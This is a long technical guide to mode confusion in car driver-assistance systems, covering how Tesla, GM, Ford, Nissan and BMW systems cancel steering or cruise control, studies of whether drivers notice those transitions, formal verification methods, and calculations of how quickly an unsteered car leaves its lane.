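The double-click setting still determines whether a Tesla now cancels cruise control together with Autosteer. In a July 2026 copy of Tesla's US Model 3 manual, the setting is called Self-Driving Activation, and choosing Single Click instead of double click makes both functions cancel when the driver takes over the steering. Some cars do not have the setting, and the manual gives no separate rule for them.

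The logic has changed over time. In the 2018 Model 3 manual, Tesla described only one outcome of manual steering, which was that cruise control remained active. Tesla North's *Tesla Debuts ‘Single Pull Autosteer’ Feature for Cars with Stalks* (2023) reports that the single-action option reached cars with a gear stalk in November 2023 and links it to software version 2023.38.8. In March 2025 Tesla still called the setting Autopilot Activation.

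Newer versions of the Model Y may always cancel both functions when the driver overrides the steering, although the evidence comes from owners. In a complaint to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, the owner of a 2026 Model Y reported that both functions switched off when they swerved to avoid another car on a busy interstate, and that regenerative braking slowed the car abruptly in its new lane (NHTSA, 2025). The owner's 2021 Model Y had kept cruise control on after a steering override. An online petition, *Tesla – Bring Back the Double-Click Autopilot Activation!*, also attributes the change to the new Model Y and adds that the setting has disappeared from the menu. Nobody has independently verified the complaint, and a petition is weak evidence, but both accounts fit the Single Click rule in Tesla's manual.

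Tesla writes in the manual that the Model 3 slows by regenerative braking, rather than coasting, when Autosteer cancels. This could mislead someone filling in a table, because it must apply only when cruise control has stopped too. After a steering override under Double Click, cruise control is still holding the speed. The Canadian Model S chapter has much the same sentence, so it does not settle what cruise control does in that car after a steering override.

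Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), also steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision but adds turns, junctions and city streets. According to Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* chapter in a Cybertruck manual archived in December 2024, cruise control stayed active when the driver overrode the system by steering. The corresponding Model S chapter of May 2026 does not include this statement. According to that chapter, cruise control and Autosteer are also unavailable as separate features while Full Self-Driving is enabled, which suggests that no function now stays active after a steering override. A road test would have to confirm this, since the two manuals cover different vehicles.

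The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, tested four manufacturers' systems with the same manoeuvre, a gentle move from one side of the lane to the other. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), this manoeuvre stops lane centring in Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise. Lane centring continues in Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, which let the driver choose the position in the lane. Owners of either design tended to believe that their own system stayed on.

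The two systems that stop lane centring also restore it differently. In the Tesla, lane centring is off until the driver switches it on again. In GM's Super Cruise, it is suppressed and can resume by itself, but only after the driver has brought the car back to the middle of the lane and stopped steering, and even then it may take a while. If the driver has already let go of the wheel, no one is steering during that delay.

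Van der Ploeg and colleagues found that when the driver was distracted, the BMW switched from Assisted Driving Mode Plus, its hands-free mode, to Assisted Driving Mode, in which the driver must hold the wheel. The car still steered and controlled its speed, so only the driver's task changed. Switching the system off and on again with two presses of the button also put the car in the hands-on mode, even if it had been in the hands-free mode before.

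The team found no transition from Level 3 to Level 2. BMW's manual was unclear about what follows Personal Pilot, the Level 3 mode, so they tested it. When they started in Level 2 and then entered Level 3, the car switched to manual control after Level 3 ended. A driver who expected it to return to Level 2 would wrongly assume it was still controlling steering and speed. The team tested only one car, in a small number of runs.

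The table below collects these entries. Any date beside a manual is the date of the stored copy. The BMW entries come from a September 2025 report that used a 2024 manual.

| System, source and date | Event | What stops | What continues | Signal | How it returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 3 set to Double Click; Tesla, July 2026 | Driver steers | Autosteer | Cruise control | Chime; icon turns grey or disappears | Driver presses the scroll button twice |
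| Model 3 set to Single Click; Tesla, July 2026 | Driver steers | Autosteer and cruise control | Nothing | Chime; icon turns grey or disappears | Driver presses the scroll button once |
| Model 3 with Navigate on Autosteer; Tesla, July 2026 | Car leaves a controlled-access highway | Navigate on Autosteer | Autosteer and cruise control | Chime; one blue line becomes two | By itself on the next such highway, if the driver has set it to start on every trip |
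| Cybertruck, Full Self-Driving; Tesla, December 2024 | Driver steers | Full Self-Driving | Cruise control | Unknown | Unknown |
| Model S, Full Self-Driving; Tesla, May 2026 | Driver steers | Full Self-Driving | Apparently nothing | Not specified for this event | Driver presses the scroll button |
| GM Super Cruise; IIHS, November 2024 | Driver steers within the lane | Lane centring | Not reported | Not reported | By itself, once the car is centred and the driver stops steering |
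| Ford BlueCruise; IIHS, November 2024 | Driver steers within the lane | Nothing | Lane centring | None needed | Not applicable |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist; IIHS, November 2024 | Driver steers within the lane | Nothing | Lane centring | None needed | Not applicable |
| BMW 740d, hands-free mode; van der Ploeg and colleagues, September 2025 | Driver is distracted | Permission to drive hands-free | Steering support and Distance Control | Not recorded | Driver releases the wheel when the display shows the mode is ready |
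| BMW 740d, hands-free mode; van der Ploeg and colleagues, September 2025 | Driver presses the accelerator | Distance Control | Steering support (inferred) | Not recorded | By itself, when the driver releases the pedal |
| BMW 740d, Personal Pilot; van der Ploeg and colleagues, September 2025 | Conditions for Level 3 end | Personal Pilot | Nothing; the driver has manual control | Takeover request | Driver switches it on when the car offers it again |

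Each entry should give the model year, market, software version and relevant settings as well as a date. For example, two texts for the same Model 3, both stored in July 2026, differ on what cancels Autosteer. In the US text, it cancels when the driver takes over steering manually, while the Tesla text for Ireland keeps the older manual's rule that even slight force is enough. Neither gives a figure that an analyst could test, so the analyst has to measure the threshold at the wheel. Equipment also changes. InsideEVs reported that Tesla had removed lane centring from its base models, and the list for a car without lane centring should not include its loss as a transition.

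### Design features that invite mode confusion

An analyst can also search a finished table for features that tend to confuse operators. Nancy Leveson and colleagues published the best-known list of such features in *Analyzing Software Specifications for Mode Confusion Potential* (1997). Its six entries are based largely on experience with aircraft, but current cars have examples of all six.

Interface interpretation errors occur when the operator takes an input or display to mean something different from what it means in the machine's design. In a Tesla, one press of the scroll button starts only cruise control under the Double Click setting, but also starts Autosteer under Single Click. A driver who switches between cars with different settings could easily mistake which functions the press has started.

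Inconsistent behaviour means that the same action has different effects in different modes. Pressing the BMW's accelerator has at least three different effects. In the hands-on mode, it overrides the system. In the hands-free mode, it switches Distance Control off until the driver releases the pedal. In Level 3, it does nothing unless the driver is also holding the wheel.

In the worked example, "U" marks indirect mode changes, which were discussed earlier for cockpits, and "U?" marks unintended side effects. Under the Single Click rule, a swerve has two side effects, because it ends speed control as well as lane centring.

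Operator authority limits restrict what the operator can make the machine do. They often exist for good safety reasons, but they can block the right action in an unusual situation. One of the BMW's test drivers encountered such a limit. Personal Pilot had been active for only a few seconds when the traffic ahead sped up and the car asked him to take over. He was already well placed in the lane and the gap in front was growing, so he pressed the accelerator to the floor. His hands were touching the wheel too lightly for the car to detect them, and it did not respond to the pedal until he gripped the wheel. Van der Ploeg and colleagues point out that the UN regulation on Level 3 lane keeping requires this restriction, but they suggest that a sound could have alerted him to what was missing.

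The last entry is a lack of appropriate feedback, such as the dark lights in the BMW's steering wheel. The test team also noted that the display showed no clear reason when the car suddenly began or abandoned a manoeuvre.

Leveson's list provides useful questions to ask about each row, but a match doesn't prove that the design is bad. Any car that stops steering when it can no longer detect the lane makes an indirect mode change, but continuing to steer without detecting it would be worse. The list also separates the machine's design from a particular operator's beliefs about it, so it cannot show whether that driver would be surprised.

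### Comparing the machine with the driver's model

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann described a stricter test in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002). They represent the machine as one set of modes and transitions and the operator's understanding of it as another. The operator's version comes from the manual, training and the display. It can be much simpler than the machine, because it only has to let the operator distinguish modes that require different behaviour and correctly predict which of them will come next.

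The analyst starts the machine model and the operator's model in the same mode and feeds them the same events. Degani and Heymann call the resulting pair of modes an error state if the two modes require different things of the operator. They call it a blocking state if the operator can trigger a change that is missing from the operator's model, and an augmenting state if that model contains a change that the machine will not make.

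The BMW tests include examples of the last two. A driver who had learned from the manual that the hands-free mode starts automatically would not expect to start it by letting go of the wheel, so the combination is a blocking state. The driver who pressed the accelerator during the takeover request expected a change to manual control that the car did not make, so that combination is an augmenting state.

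An error state can develop in the invented car within three events. Suppose the driver has often crossed short gaps in the lane markings on straight roads. Each time, the steering icon turned grey, the driver steered lightly, and lane centring resumed by itself, so the driver has concluded that it always resumes when the markings return. Each pair in the table lists ACC first and lane centring second.

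| Event | Actual mode | Mode in the driver's model | Steering icon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | On, on | On, on | Green |
| Lane markings disappear | On, suppressed | On, suppressed | Grey |
| Driver steers firmly round a bend | On, off | On, suppressed | Grey |
| Lane markings reappear | On, off | On, on | Grey |

The two models first differ in the third row, but this does no immediate harm because the driver has to steer in either case. At the next event, the driver relaxes their grip, expecting the car to steer, and no one is steering. ACC holds the speed throughout. The chime doesn't sound at the bend because, in this car, it sounds only when lane centring stops steering, which had already happened.

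This driver noticed the first transition and responded correctly. The fault lies in the display, which shows the same grey icon for suppressed and off even though the car will react differently when the markings return. A driver who looked at the icon after the bend could not have told which mode the car was in. A second look after the markings returned would have helped, because the icon should have been green by then. Degani and Heymann's method finds this kind of ambiguity before anyone builds the car, since it needs only the machine's rules, the display's rules and a plausible description of what the driver believes.

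### Searching every sequence

An analyst comparing the two models by hand will try the sequences that seem likely, and might not think of the one above. The invented car has eight kinds of event, including the three that restore functions, so there are up to 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 sequences of three events. Most are uninteresting and some are impossible.

Model checking does this work automatically. A program starts from the initial pair of modes, applies every possible event, records each new pair and repeats until it finds no more. If a pair breaks a rule, such as "the driver never expects the car to steer when lane centring is off", the program prints the events that led to it. The invented car has seven modes and the driver's model has at most seven, so there are at most 49 pairs and a complete search is trivial. Ten functions with three states each would give up to 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049,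 modes and about 3.5 billion pairs, although dependencies between functions would eliminate many of them.

John Rushby applied the technique to the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner in *Using Model Checking to Help Discover Mode Confusions and Other Automation Surprises* (2002). As the aircraft nears its selected altitude, the autopilot enters a mode that levels it off. If the pilot adjusts the rate of climb at that moment, the autopilot leaves this mode and the aircraft can climb past the selected altitude. Rushby described the autopilot and a simple version of the pilot's expectations as two state machines, and a program called Murphi found the sequence in which they diverged. He suggested that the operator's model could come from training material, human factors experts or a basic requirement that the machine behave consistently.

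Shaikh and Krishnan (2013), in *A Framework for Analysing Driver Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, extended the approach to a convoy of vehicles with ACC. They wrote one model for the road and its hazards, one for the vehicle and one for the driver, whose reaction time depended on fatigue and on how the driver gave commands. The program ran the models in a loop and checked after each pass whether the vehicles were a safe distance apart. Published studies did not show how factors such as terrain and time at the wheel combine to produce fatigue, so they supplied several candidate formulas and used the model checker to test them all. If the distance stayed safe under every formula, the result did not depend on which one was right.

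Their checker examined only a limited number of passes through the loop, so a violation was conclusive for the model, but a finding of "safe" held only up to that limit. They also did not validate the driver model, which they regarded as a record of their assumptions. The same caution applies to Rushby's and to Degani and Heymann's methods, because a search is exhaustive only over the events and beliefs that someone has written down. If the driver of the invented car held a different mistaken belief, the analyst would need another model to find the resulting error.

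None of these methods shows how often a mismatch occurs. The three-event sequence requires worn markings, a bend at the right moment and a driver with a particular belief, and the search assigns no probability to any of them. Its output can look the same for a confusion that affects thousands of drivers a day and one that never occurs on the road. Van der Ploeg and colleagues likewise identified ways confusion could arise but did not calculate the risk of harm. They also warned that tracing transitions could miss confusion within a single mode.

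The incident with the BMW's accelerator shows that the effect of a transition can depend on circumstances the table leaves out. The transition was identical in every run, but it caused trouble only when the traffic ahead pulled away a few seconds after the system had started. Other drivers had no difficulty because they had no urgent need to speed up or brake and reached for the wheel first.

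## How to judge whether a driver will notice a transition

A transition table records the signal a car gives at each change of mode, but an assessor also has to judge whether a driver would notice it. Asking drivers is a poor way to find out. In *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues surveyed drivers of Level 2 cars online. Respondents agreed that they always knew when the car was in its partially automated mode, with an average score of 4.42 on a scale from 1 to 5. But a driver who missed a transition without realising it would have no reason to give a lower score.

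Researchers who observed drivers saw more confusion than this score suggests. Sometimes the car gave the driver almost nothing to notice, and sometimes the driver overlooked or misread a signal.

### The car moves as it did before

When lane centring drops out on a straight road, the car may hold its lane for several seconds, which gives the driver more time to respond but little movement to notice. On a bend, the car runs wide almost at once, which is a strong cue but leaves little time to act on it. A driver with a firm grip may also feel the wheel go slack when the motor stops steering, but a driver whose hands are off the wheel will not.

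Banks, Eriksson and colleagues (2018) show how long a mistaken belief can last under these conditions. For *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, they filmed twelve people driving a Tesla Model S for about 40 minutes each on public roads and motorways in Warwickshire. The car ran version 7 of Autopilot, Tesla's combination of Autosteer and cruise control. All twelve had used ACC and lane keeping before, and a safety driver sat beside them.

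One driver wanted to see whether Autopilot would leave the carriageway by itself. The driver signalled, asked "will it do it?" and kept both hands near the wheel without gripping it. A small accidental force on the wheel then switched Autopilot off. The driver's hands stayed where they were, and the car carried on along the carriageway with nobody steering. Eventually the driver took hold of the wheel and said, "Don't worry, I had a handle on it", still unaware that Autopilot had been off. The car would also have gone straight on if Autopilot had been on but unable to take the exit, so its path was consistent with the driver's belief that Autopilot was still on.

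Banks and colleagues describe this as a change from Autopilot to manual driving, but the car may have changed to a partial mode. If it followed the same rule as the 2018 Model 3, it was still holding its speed, which would have given the driver one more reason to think that all was well.

### The remaining function makes the automation seem intact

The two functions of a Level 2 car differ in how much a driver feels when they stop. When ACC stops, many cars slow down, and the driver feels it. When lane centring stops but ACC continues, the car still closes up to slower traffic, brakes behind it and pulls away again, which a driver can easily take as proof that "the system" is on.

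CleanTechnica's *1st Real Drive With Tesla Autopilot (Including A Few “Warning Shots”)* (2017) describes this from a driver's perspective. After a little time with Autopilot, the writer felt more like a passenger than a driver, and concluded that drivers have to keep track of ACC and Autosteer separately, because Autosteer may be off while ACC is on. This is one person's account of a first drive, but it precisely describes the mistake of assuming that Autosteer is on because ACC is.

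In *Driver trust & mode confusion in an on-road study*, Wilson, Yang and colleagues (2020) observed 21 people driving a partially automated car on a public highway in ordinary traffic. The drivers accidentally switched the automation off many times because they had trouble with the physical controls. Some then believed the car was still driving when they were responsible for it themselves, which the researchers attributed partly to a lack of cues about the change.

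Mica Endsley, a human factors specialist, kept a six-month record of her own driving in a Tesla Model S and published it in 2017. She reported mode confusion and unexpected interactions between modes, among other problems. One driver cannot represent the rest, but she knew the research on automation better than almost any other owner. Banks and colleagues cite her case as a sign that experience and expertise do not remove the problem.

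None of these studies gives a dependable rate. Banks and colleagues counted five mode confusions, by four of their twelve drivers, in about eight hours of driving, or roughly one every hour and a half. Their film came from an earlier experiment in which drivers switched Autopilot on and off when prompted, so there were more transitions than on a normal trip. But they counted a confusion when a driver named the wrong mode, so they could have missed confused drivers who kept quiet. A diary has a similar gap, since its author can only record the mistakes she later discovers.

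The studies also cover older cars. Since Banks and colleagues tested Tesla's software, the company has replaced it many times and changed which functions a steering input cancels. The findings show that drivers can lose track of a mode while sober, alert and under observation, but the numbers should not be applied to a 2026 car.

### The display change is small and the driver is looking elsewhere

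A driver who is properly supervising a Level 2 car watches the road, so an icon on the instrument panel or touchscreen is outside the centre of view, where people are poor at seeing small colour changes. Banks and colleagues call this a paradox of the design, because Autopilot may free drivers to look outside more, but they then look less at the display that shows its state.

Their counts of the car's hands-on warnings give some idea of the size of the effect. When a driver's hands had been off the wheel for 60 seconds, the display showed a message telling them to hold it. This happened 20 times, to eleven of the twelve drivers. If the driver did nothing for another 15 seconds, a tone sounded. The tone sounded seven times, so about a third of the messages got no response within 15 seconds. Some drivers may have read the message and ignored it, but Banks and colleagues concluded that the visual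 warning was not conspicuous enough.

Ford found a much larger effect in June 2018, when it had more than 40 people try Super Cruise in a competitor's car, a Cadillac CT6, on a highway near Grand Rapids, Michigan. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* (2026), 80% of them missed the first flashing green light warning them to take back control of the wheel, though they noticed the later warnings. One in four wrongly believed that Super Cruise would bring the car back if its steering failed and it left the lane.

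The test suggests that an assessor should check whether the signal escalates. The drivers who missed the green light got further warnings and noticed those. After many partial transitions, however, the icon turns grey and stays grey, and nothing further happens until the driver notices the car's position in the lane. An icon that turns grey is also a weaker signal than a flashing light that calls for action, but the test doesn't quite show that even more drivers would miss it, because the drivers were new to the car and Ford was asking about a single warning.

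In 2019 Ford tested a prototype of the system that became BlueCruise on Highway 101 in California. More than half the drivers failed to press the correct button for adaptive cruise control, and 60% wrongly believed the system would reposition the car if it veered out of its lane. In a simulated event that required the driver to take control, 10% did not respond to the first prompts.

GM and Ford dispute that these results describe cars on sale now. A GM spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the 2018 study does not reflect the current system or GM customers' familiarity with hands-free driving, and that GM has validated Super Cruise over 800 million miles. Ford said it refined the dashboard graphics and the wording of its alerts before the 2021 launch. It also said that nearly all the subjects in its pre-launch tests understood the critical features after one drive, and that neither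 its research nor its customers' comments have shown confusion since.

These replies are partly reasonable, since an eight-year-old test of first-time users is weak evidence about an experienced owner of a current Cadillac. But total miles driven doesn't measure how many drivers miss a green light, and a driver can understand a system perfectly after one session and still fail to see an icon change. The underlying documents are also hard to check. Ford gave them to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration during an investigation of BlueCruise. The public versions are redacted, and the newspaper based its account on unredacted copies.

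### Drivers who look may still misread the display

IIHS tested comprehension separately from attention by asking people to interpret the display of a 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class with Drive Pilot, a Level 2 system. Some received training beforehand. According to FenderBender's *Tesla Drivers Confused by Autopilot Mode* (2019), almost everyone could tell when adaptive cruise control had changed the car's speed or detected a vehicle ahead. Most struggled, with or without training, when the system had not detected a vehicle that was still out of range.

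The study also included moments when lane centring was inactive. As usually reported, most untrained participants had difficulty recognising this. Many trained participants recognised it but often could not explain why the function had stopped. In both cases, the difficult displays were those that showed something missing, which is how displays normally indicate a lost function. The E-Class's software is now several generations out of date, but many cars still mark an inactive function with a grey or absent symbol.

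Redrawing the symbol may not help much. Kim, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of visual user interfaces on drivers’ understanding*, combined common elements from the displays of 20 car brands into 45 versions of a Level 2 display. They showed one version to each of 1,080 drivers who had used both ACC and lane keeping, and asked who was controlling the speed and who was steering. Every version showed both functions switched on.

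The answers varied widely whichever version people saw. Over 30% said the car was fully in control of speed and distance, while over 8% said the driver was. For steering, about 16% said the car, over 18% said the driver, and the rest chose some form of sharing. Changing the graphics for cruise control or the lane made no statistically significant difference. Some of this variation is reasonable, because many lane-keeping systems only assist and the driver does share the steering. But a driver who isn't sure what the car is doing when the icon is green will learn little from seeing it turn grey.

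Words worked better than graphics. When the display combined a picture of hands on a wheel with the text "Keep hands on steering wheel", about 94% of respondents correctly said that the driver had to keep their hands on the wheel, compared with 82.5% when it showed neither. The questionnaire's introduction had already told everyone the rule, so about one in six of those who saw neither the picture nor the text failed to give an answer they had just read. Respondents were looking at a still picture with no road to watch, so the study measured how well people understand a display they are looking at. It did not measure whether they would look at it while driving.

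Drivers may also break a rule they understand. In Kim and colleagues' on-road study of a car with several levels of automation, some drivers took their hands off the wheel after the car dropped from Level 3 to Level 2, although they knew they had to keep them on.

### Sounds, nuisance alarms and habit

Drivers can hear a sound wherever they are looking. In the Warwickshire study, the tone brought most drivers' hands back to the wheel after the written message had failed. But drivers have to recognise a tone as well as hear it. One driver heard the tone after 75 seconds without touching the wheel, looked confused and did nothing. The safety driver had to point to the display and explain what to do, and the driver took another two seconds to put their hands on the wheel.

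Modern cars chime for many reasons. In a Tesla, a chime may accompany a steering override, the end of Navigate on Autosteer or an order to take over immediately, and each requires something different of the driver. If the chimes sound alike, the driver has to look at the display to tell them apart, just as they would to see an icon. There is little direct evidence about how often drivers confuse such tones, so an assessor should compare them by listening in the car.

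Designers probably don't make the signal for every transition loud and distinctive because some would be nuisance alarms, which sound when the driver doesn't need them. For example, a driver who overrides the system by pulling the wheel to avoid a piece of tyre is already steering, so a voice ordering them to steer would be absurd. A soft chime for the transition that follows is sensible at the moment it sounds, but the driver needs a signal a second or two later, when the danger has passed and they relax their grip.

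Losses of lane markings raise a different difficulty because they can happen often. Suppose lane centring drops out 30 times in a driver's week, and the driver already has the wheel in hand 29 of those times. An alarm at every dropout would be useful only once and would annoy the driver the other 29 times. Kim (2024), in *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles*, notes that sound draws attention effectively but also irritates drivers, and an irritated driver may turn the sound down or switch the function off.

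One driver in Warwickshire stopped using Autopilot for the rest of a trip after an unnecessary alarm. The car ahead had stopped in a lane for turning right, which a human driver would hardly consider a hazard, but Autopilot set off a flashing collision warning and a sound. The driver, whose hands were on the wheel, quickly took over. Banks and colleagues warn that repeated false alarms may lead people to stop using a system altogether.

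The same 30 dropouts also affect a driver who keeps using the system. If 29 of 30 chimes require no change from the driver, the driver can reasonably learn that the chime means nothing and will ignore the thirtieth too. A quiet signal is less annoying, but it does not prevent this learning, which comes from how rarely the signal has mattered. This argument is plausible and fits what is known about alarms in general. However, except for Endsley's, the road studies described here lasted less than an hour per driver, which was too short to measure the effect.

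### Drivers disagree about what an input cancels

A driver may also miss a transition because they misunderstand what their own input does. The largest study of these beliefs is *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?* by Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024). Between December 2022 and February 2023, they surveyed people online who had held a driving licence for more than a year, mostly in the United States and Britain. After discarding incomplete and very hasty questionnaires, they had 838 respondents, of whom 435 had used ACC, 284 lane keeping and 229 both.

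Each respondent considered seven short scenarios. In three, the driver of a car in partial automation (Level 2) pressed the brake, turned the steering wheel to override the car, or pressed the accelerator to exceed the set speed. Another three repeated these actions in conditional automation (Level 3), and in the last, the Level 3 car asked the driver to take over. After each scenario, respondents said whether the driver or the car would then mainly control the speed, the distance to other vehicles and the steering. The table gives the percentage who chose the driver, and the rest chose the car.

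| Event | Task | Driver, in partial automation | Driver, in conditional automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake pedal | Speed | 87.4% | 82.8% |
| | Distance | 84.8% | 74.1% |
| | Steering | 76.9% | 51.9% |
| Steering wheel | Speed | 46.1% | 43.4% |
| | Distance | 47.1% | 43.4% |
| | Steering | 93.9% | 85.4% |
| Accelerator | Speed | 86.4% | 82.3% |
| | Distance | 73.0% | 67.3% |
| | Steering | 55.6% | 40.8% |
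| Takeover request | Speed | Not asked | 92.9% |
| | Distance | Not asked | 93.2% |
| | Steering | Not asked | 94.1% |

People mostly agreed about who would handle the task belonging to the control they had touched, but they disagreed about the other task. After a steering input in partial automation, 46.1% said that the driver would control the speed and 53.9% said that the car would. Opinion was almost as evenly split about who steers after the driver presses the accelerator, with 55.6% saying the driver. The paper's text attributes that 55.6% to the car, but the chart and the regression coefficients both show that it belongs to the driver. Fewer than 3% of answers were "I don't know".

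Kim and colleagues compared the answers with the owner's manuals of nine brands. In all nine cars, braking switched ACC off, as most respondents expected. Steering did not switch ACC off in any of them, though nearly half the respondents expected it to. Steering did switch the steering function off in five of the nine cars, while the other four kept it on. A belief that was correct in a driver's old car can therefore be wrong in a car of another brand.

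Under Tesla's Single Click setting, the 53.9% who expect the car to go on controlling its speed would be wrong instead. So about half of these respondents would start with the wrong expectation whichever rule a manufacturer adopts. A driver who wrongly expects the car to keep its speed will feel it slow down, but one who wrongly expects ACC to have stopped may feel nothing until the car accelerates towards a gap in the traffic or up to its set speed on an exit ramp.

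Agreement was much stronger after a takeover request, where at least 92.9% chose the driver for every task in Kim's detailed figures. After an override, the driver has to work out what to do without being asked to take over. The survey's wording probably exaggerates the contrast, because the request scenario read "The car asks you to take over control of the car", which more or less contains the answer. Respondents agreed less on how to comply. They could choose several actions, and 73% would put their hands on the wheel, 55% would press the brake, 46% would turn the wheel and 34% would press a button.

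The 93.9% who knew that they would be steering after a steering input were asked about a driver who turns the wheel "to override the car steering", and so knows that it is an override. That figure may not apply to the swerve around the tyre, because a driver who only meant to miss some debris, or whose hand leaned on the rim, has not decided to override anything. The answers about hands suggest that such a driver might then let go of the wheel. In conditional automation, 23.1% said that they would not keep their hands on the wheel after turning it. In partial automation fewer than 1% said so, but it is easier to say in a questionnaire that you would keep your hands on the wheel than to do it after an hour on a motorway.

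The survey has other limits, which are partly acknowledged in the paper. Respondents answered at a screen, and relatively few had used both functions together, so owners may learn better with practice. Respondents also read in the introduction to the scenarios that such actions "may disengage" the automation, which could have led some to choose the driver.

Owners can look up the correct answer, but many don't. In the naturalistic study of Tesla owners by Seppelt and colleagues, six of the 13 who completed the questionnaire said they had learned about Autopilot from the manual, though all of them had used more than one source. Mohammad et al. argue that drivers will find it harder to keep an accurate picture of their own vehicle as functions and interface designs multiply. They add that overlooking a mode is arguably worse than mistaking one mode for another, because drivers cannot check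 for a mode they don't know about.

### Combining the cues

Several weak cues add up to less than an assessor might expect, even though a driver needs to notice only one. Suppose that 20% of drivers would notice an icon and 70% would notice a chime. If the two were independent, 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% of drivers would miss both. In practice, a driver who is tired, talking or looking at a phone is more likely to miss both. In the worst case, everyone who misses the chime also misses the icon, so 30% miss both. With these invented figures, adding the icon to the chime alerts at most 6 more drivers in 100, unless something makes people look at the icon.

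The following questions apply to any row of a transition table. An assessor should answer them for a driver who is watching the road in ordinary traffic, and again for one who has been looking at something else.

1. What would the driver feel in the first few seconds, on a straight road and on a bend?
2. What does the remaining function go on doing that could pass for full automation?
3. Where will the driver be looking when the change happens, and can they see the visual signal from there?
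4. Does the signal state the driver's new task, or only the state of a function?
5. Does a sound accompany the change, and does a similar sound accompany events that need no action?
6. Does the signal repeat or grow stronger if the driver does nothing?
7. How often does this change happen in normal use, and how often does it require the driver to do anything differently?
8. What would a driver who had never read the manual expect the triggering event to cancel?
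9. What evidence supports each answer, and did it come from this model and software version?

A quick survey like the one Kim and colleagues ran suits Question 8, if the wording describes the movement and leaves out words such as "override" or "take over". Questions 5 and 7 need time in the car. An assessor can largely answer the others at a desk, as the table below shows with two rows from the worked example's invented car. In the first row, the driver's steering torque passes the threshold. In the second, the lane markings disappear.

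| Question | Steering torque above threshold | Lane markings lost |
|---|---|---|
| Feel of the car | Mostly the driver's own steering | Almost nothing on a straight road |
| Remaining function | ACC holds speed and gap | ACC holds speed and gap |
| Direction of the driver's gaze | Probably at the obstacle | Unknown; nothing has drawn the driver's eyes to the road |
| Driver's task stated | No, only a grey icon | No, only a grey icon |
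| Sound | One chime | None |
| Escalation | None | None |
| Frequency | Depends on the driver and the threshold | High on worn roads |
| Likely expectation | Car will resume steering afterwards, or has stopped everything | Car is still steering |

Drivers are less likely to notice the transition caused by the loss of markings. On a straight road it produces no sound or new sensation, so noticing it depends on a chance look at the icon, and the assessor should assume that many drivers will find out only when the car drifts. The car does chime after the steering input, but the driver is dealing with the obstacle at that moment. A better test of that transition is what the car does a few seconds later, when the driver's grip loosens, and this car does nothing.

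## How to work out what happens if the driver does not notice

When the invented car from the worked example stops detecting the lane markings on a straight road, its driver may find out only because the car drifts. An assessor then needs to know how long the car takes to reach somewhere dangerous and how long a driver takes to notice and correct the drift. Simple mechanics gives a fair estimate of the first. The second has to come from observing drivers, and the best evidence is one study of ordinary drivers in a Cadillac and a few simulator experiments. None of them matches a partial transition exactly.

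### Five failure modes

| Failure mode | How it can begin | What the driver believes | What to calculate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody steers | Lane centring stops and ACC continues | The car is steering | Time until the car reaches the edge of its lane |
| The car speeds up when it should coast | The driver steers onto an exit ramp, which cancels lane centring but not ACC | Everything has switched off | Speed and sideways acceleration on the ramp |
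| The car steers but does not brake | The driver rests a foot on the accelerator, which suspends ACC | The car will brake for traffic | Latest moment at which the driver can brake |
| The driver looks at the display instead of the road | A chime or a new icon attracts attention | Something has changed, but it is unclear what | Distance the car drifts during the glance |
| The driver's response removes the remaining function | The driver brakes or presses a button after the first change | The other function is still on | Speed lost, and the gap to the car behind |

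Drivers can be harmed even after noticing that something has changed. A driver who hears a chime and studies the display for two seconds has noticed the transition, but nobody is watching the road or steering during that time. One transition can also lead to several failure modes in turn, so an assessor should follow each row of the transition table forward for about ten seconds and not stop at the first consequence. The later discussion of crash records considers which of these modes have caused real crashes.

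### Nobody steers: time to the edge of the lane

Suppose a car 1.8 m wide is in the middle of a lane 3.6 m wide, which leaves 0.9 m on each side. ACC holds the car's speed at 30 m/s (108 km/h), and nobody touches the wheel.

On a straight road, a car with a constant heading error reaches the lane line after *t* = *d* / (*v* sin θ), where *d* is the distance from the car's side to the line, *v* is the speed and θ is the angle between the car's heading and the lane. At 30 m/s with an error of 0.5°, the car moves sideways at 30 × sin 0.5° = 0.262 m/s, so if its side starts 0.9 m from the line, it reaches the line after 0.9 / 0.262 = 3.4 s.

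On a bend, the lane curves away from a car that has stopped turning. After *t* seconds, the car is about (*vt*)² / 2*R* from its proper path, where *R* is the radius of the bend. Setting this equal to *d* gives *t* = √(2*dR*) / *v*. For a radius of 800 m, that is √(2 × 0.9 × 800) / 30, or 1.3 s. This assumes that the car was parallel to the lane when lane centring stopped and that its front wheels straightened at once.

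The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Straight road | Bend |
|---|---|---|
| None (0.5° error; 800 m radius) | 3.4 s | 1.3 s |
| Speed of 20 m/s | 5.2 s | 1.9 s |
| Car starts 0.3 m nearer the line | 2.3 s | 1.0 s |
| Error of 1°; radius of 400 m | 1.7 s | 0.9 s |
| Error of 0.25°; radius of 2,000 m | 6.9 s | 2.0 s |
| Front wheels straighten evenly over one second | Not applicable | 1.7 s |

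The straight-road figure is the less certain of the two because nobody knows the heading error in advance. A car just steered by lane centring may point almost exactly down the lane and stay in it for ten seconds or more. But a crosswind, a sloping road surface or a hand resting on the steering wheel can increase the error, so the car crosses the line sooner than it would if the error stayed small. An assessor can replace the assumed 0.5 degrees with a measurement by switching lane centring off on a closed track and recording the drift.

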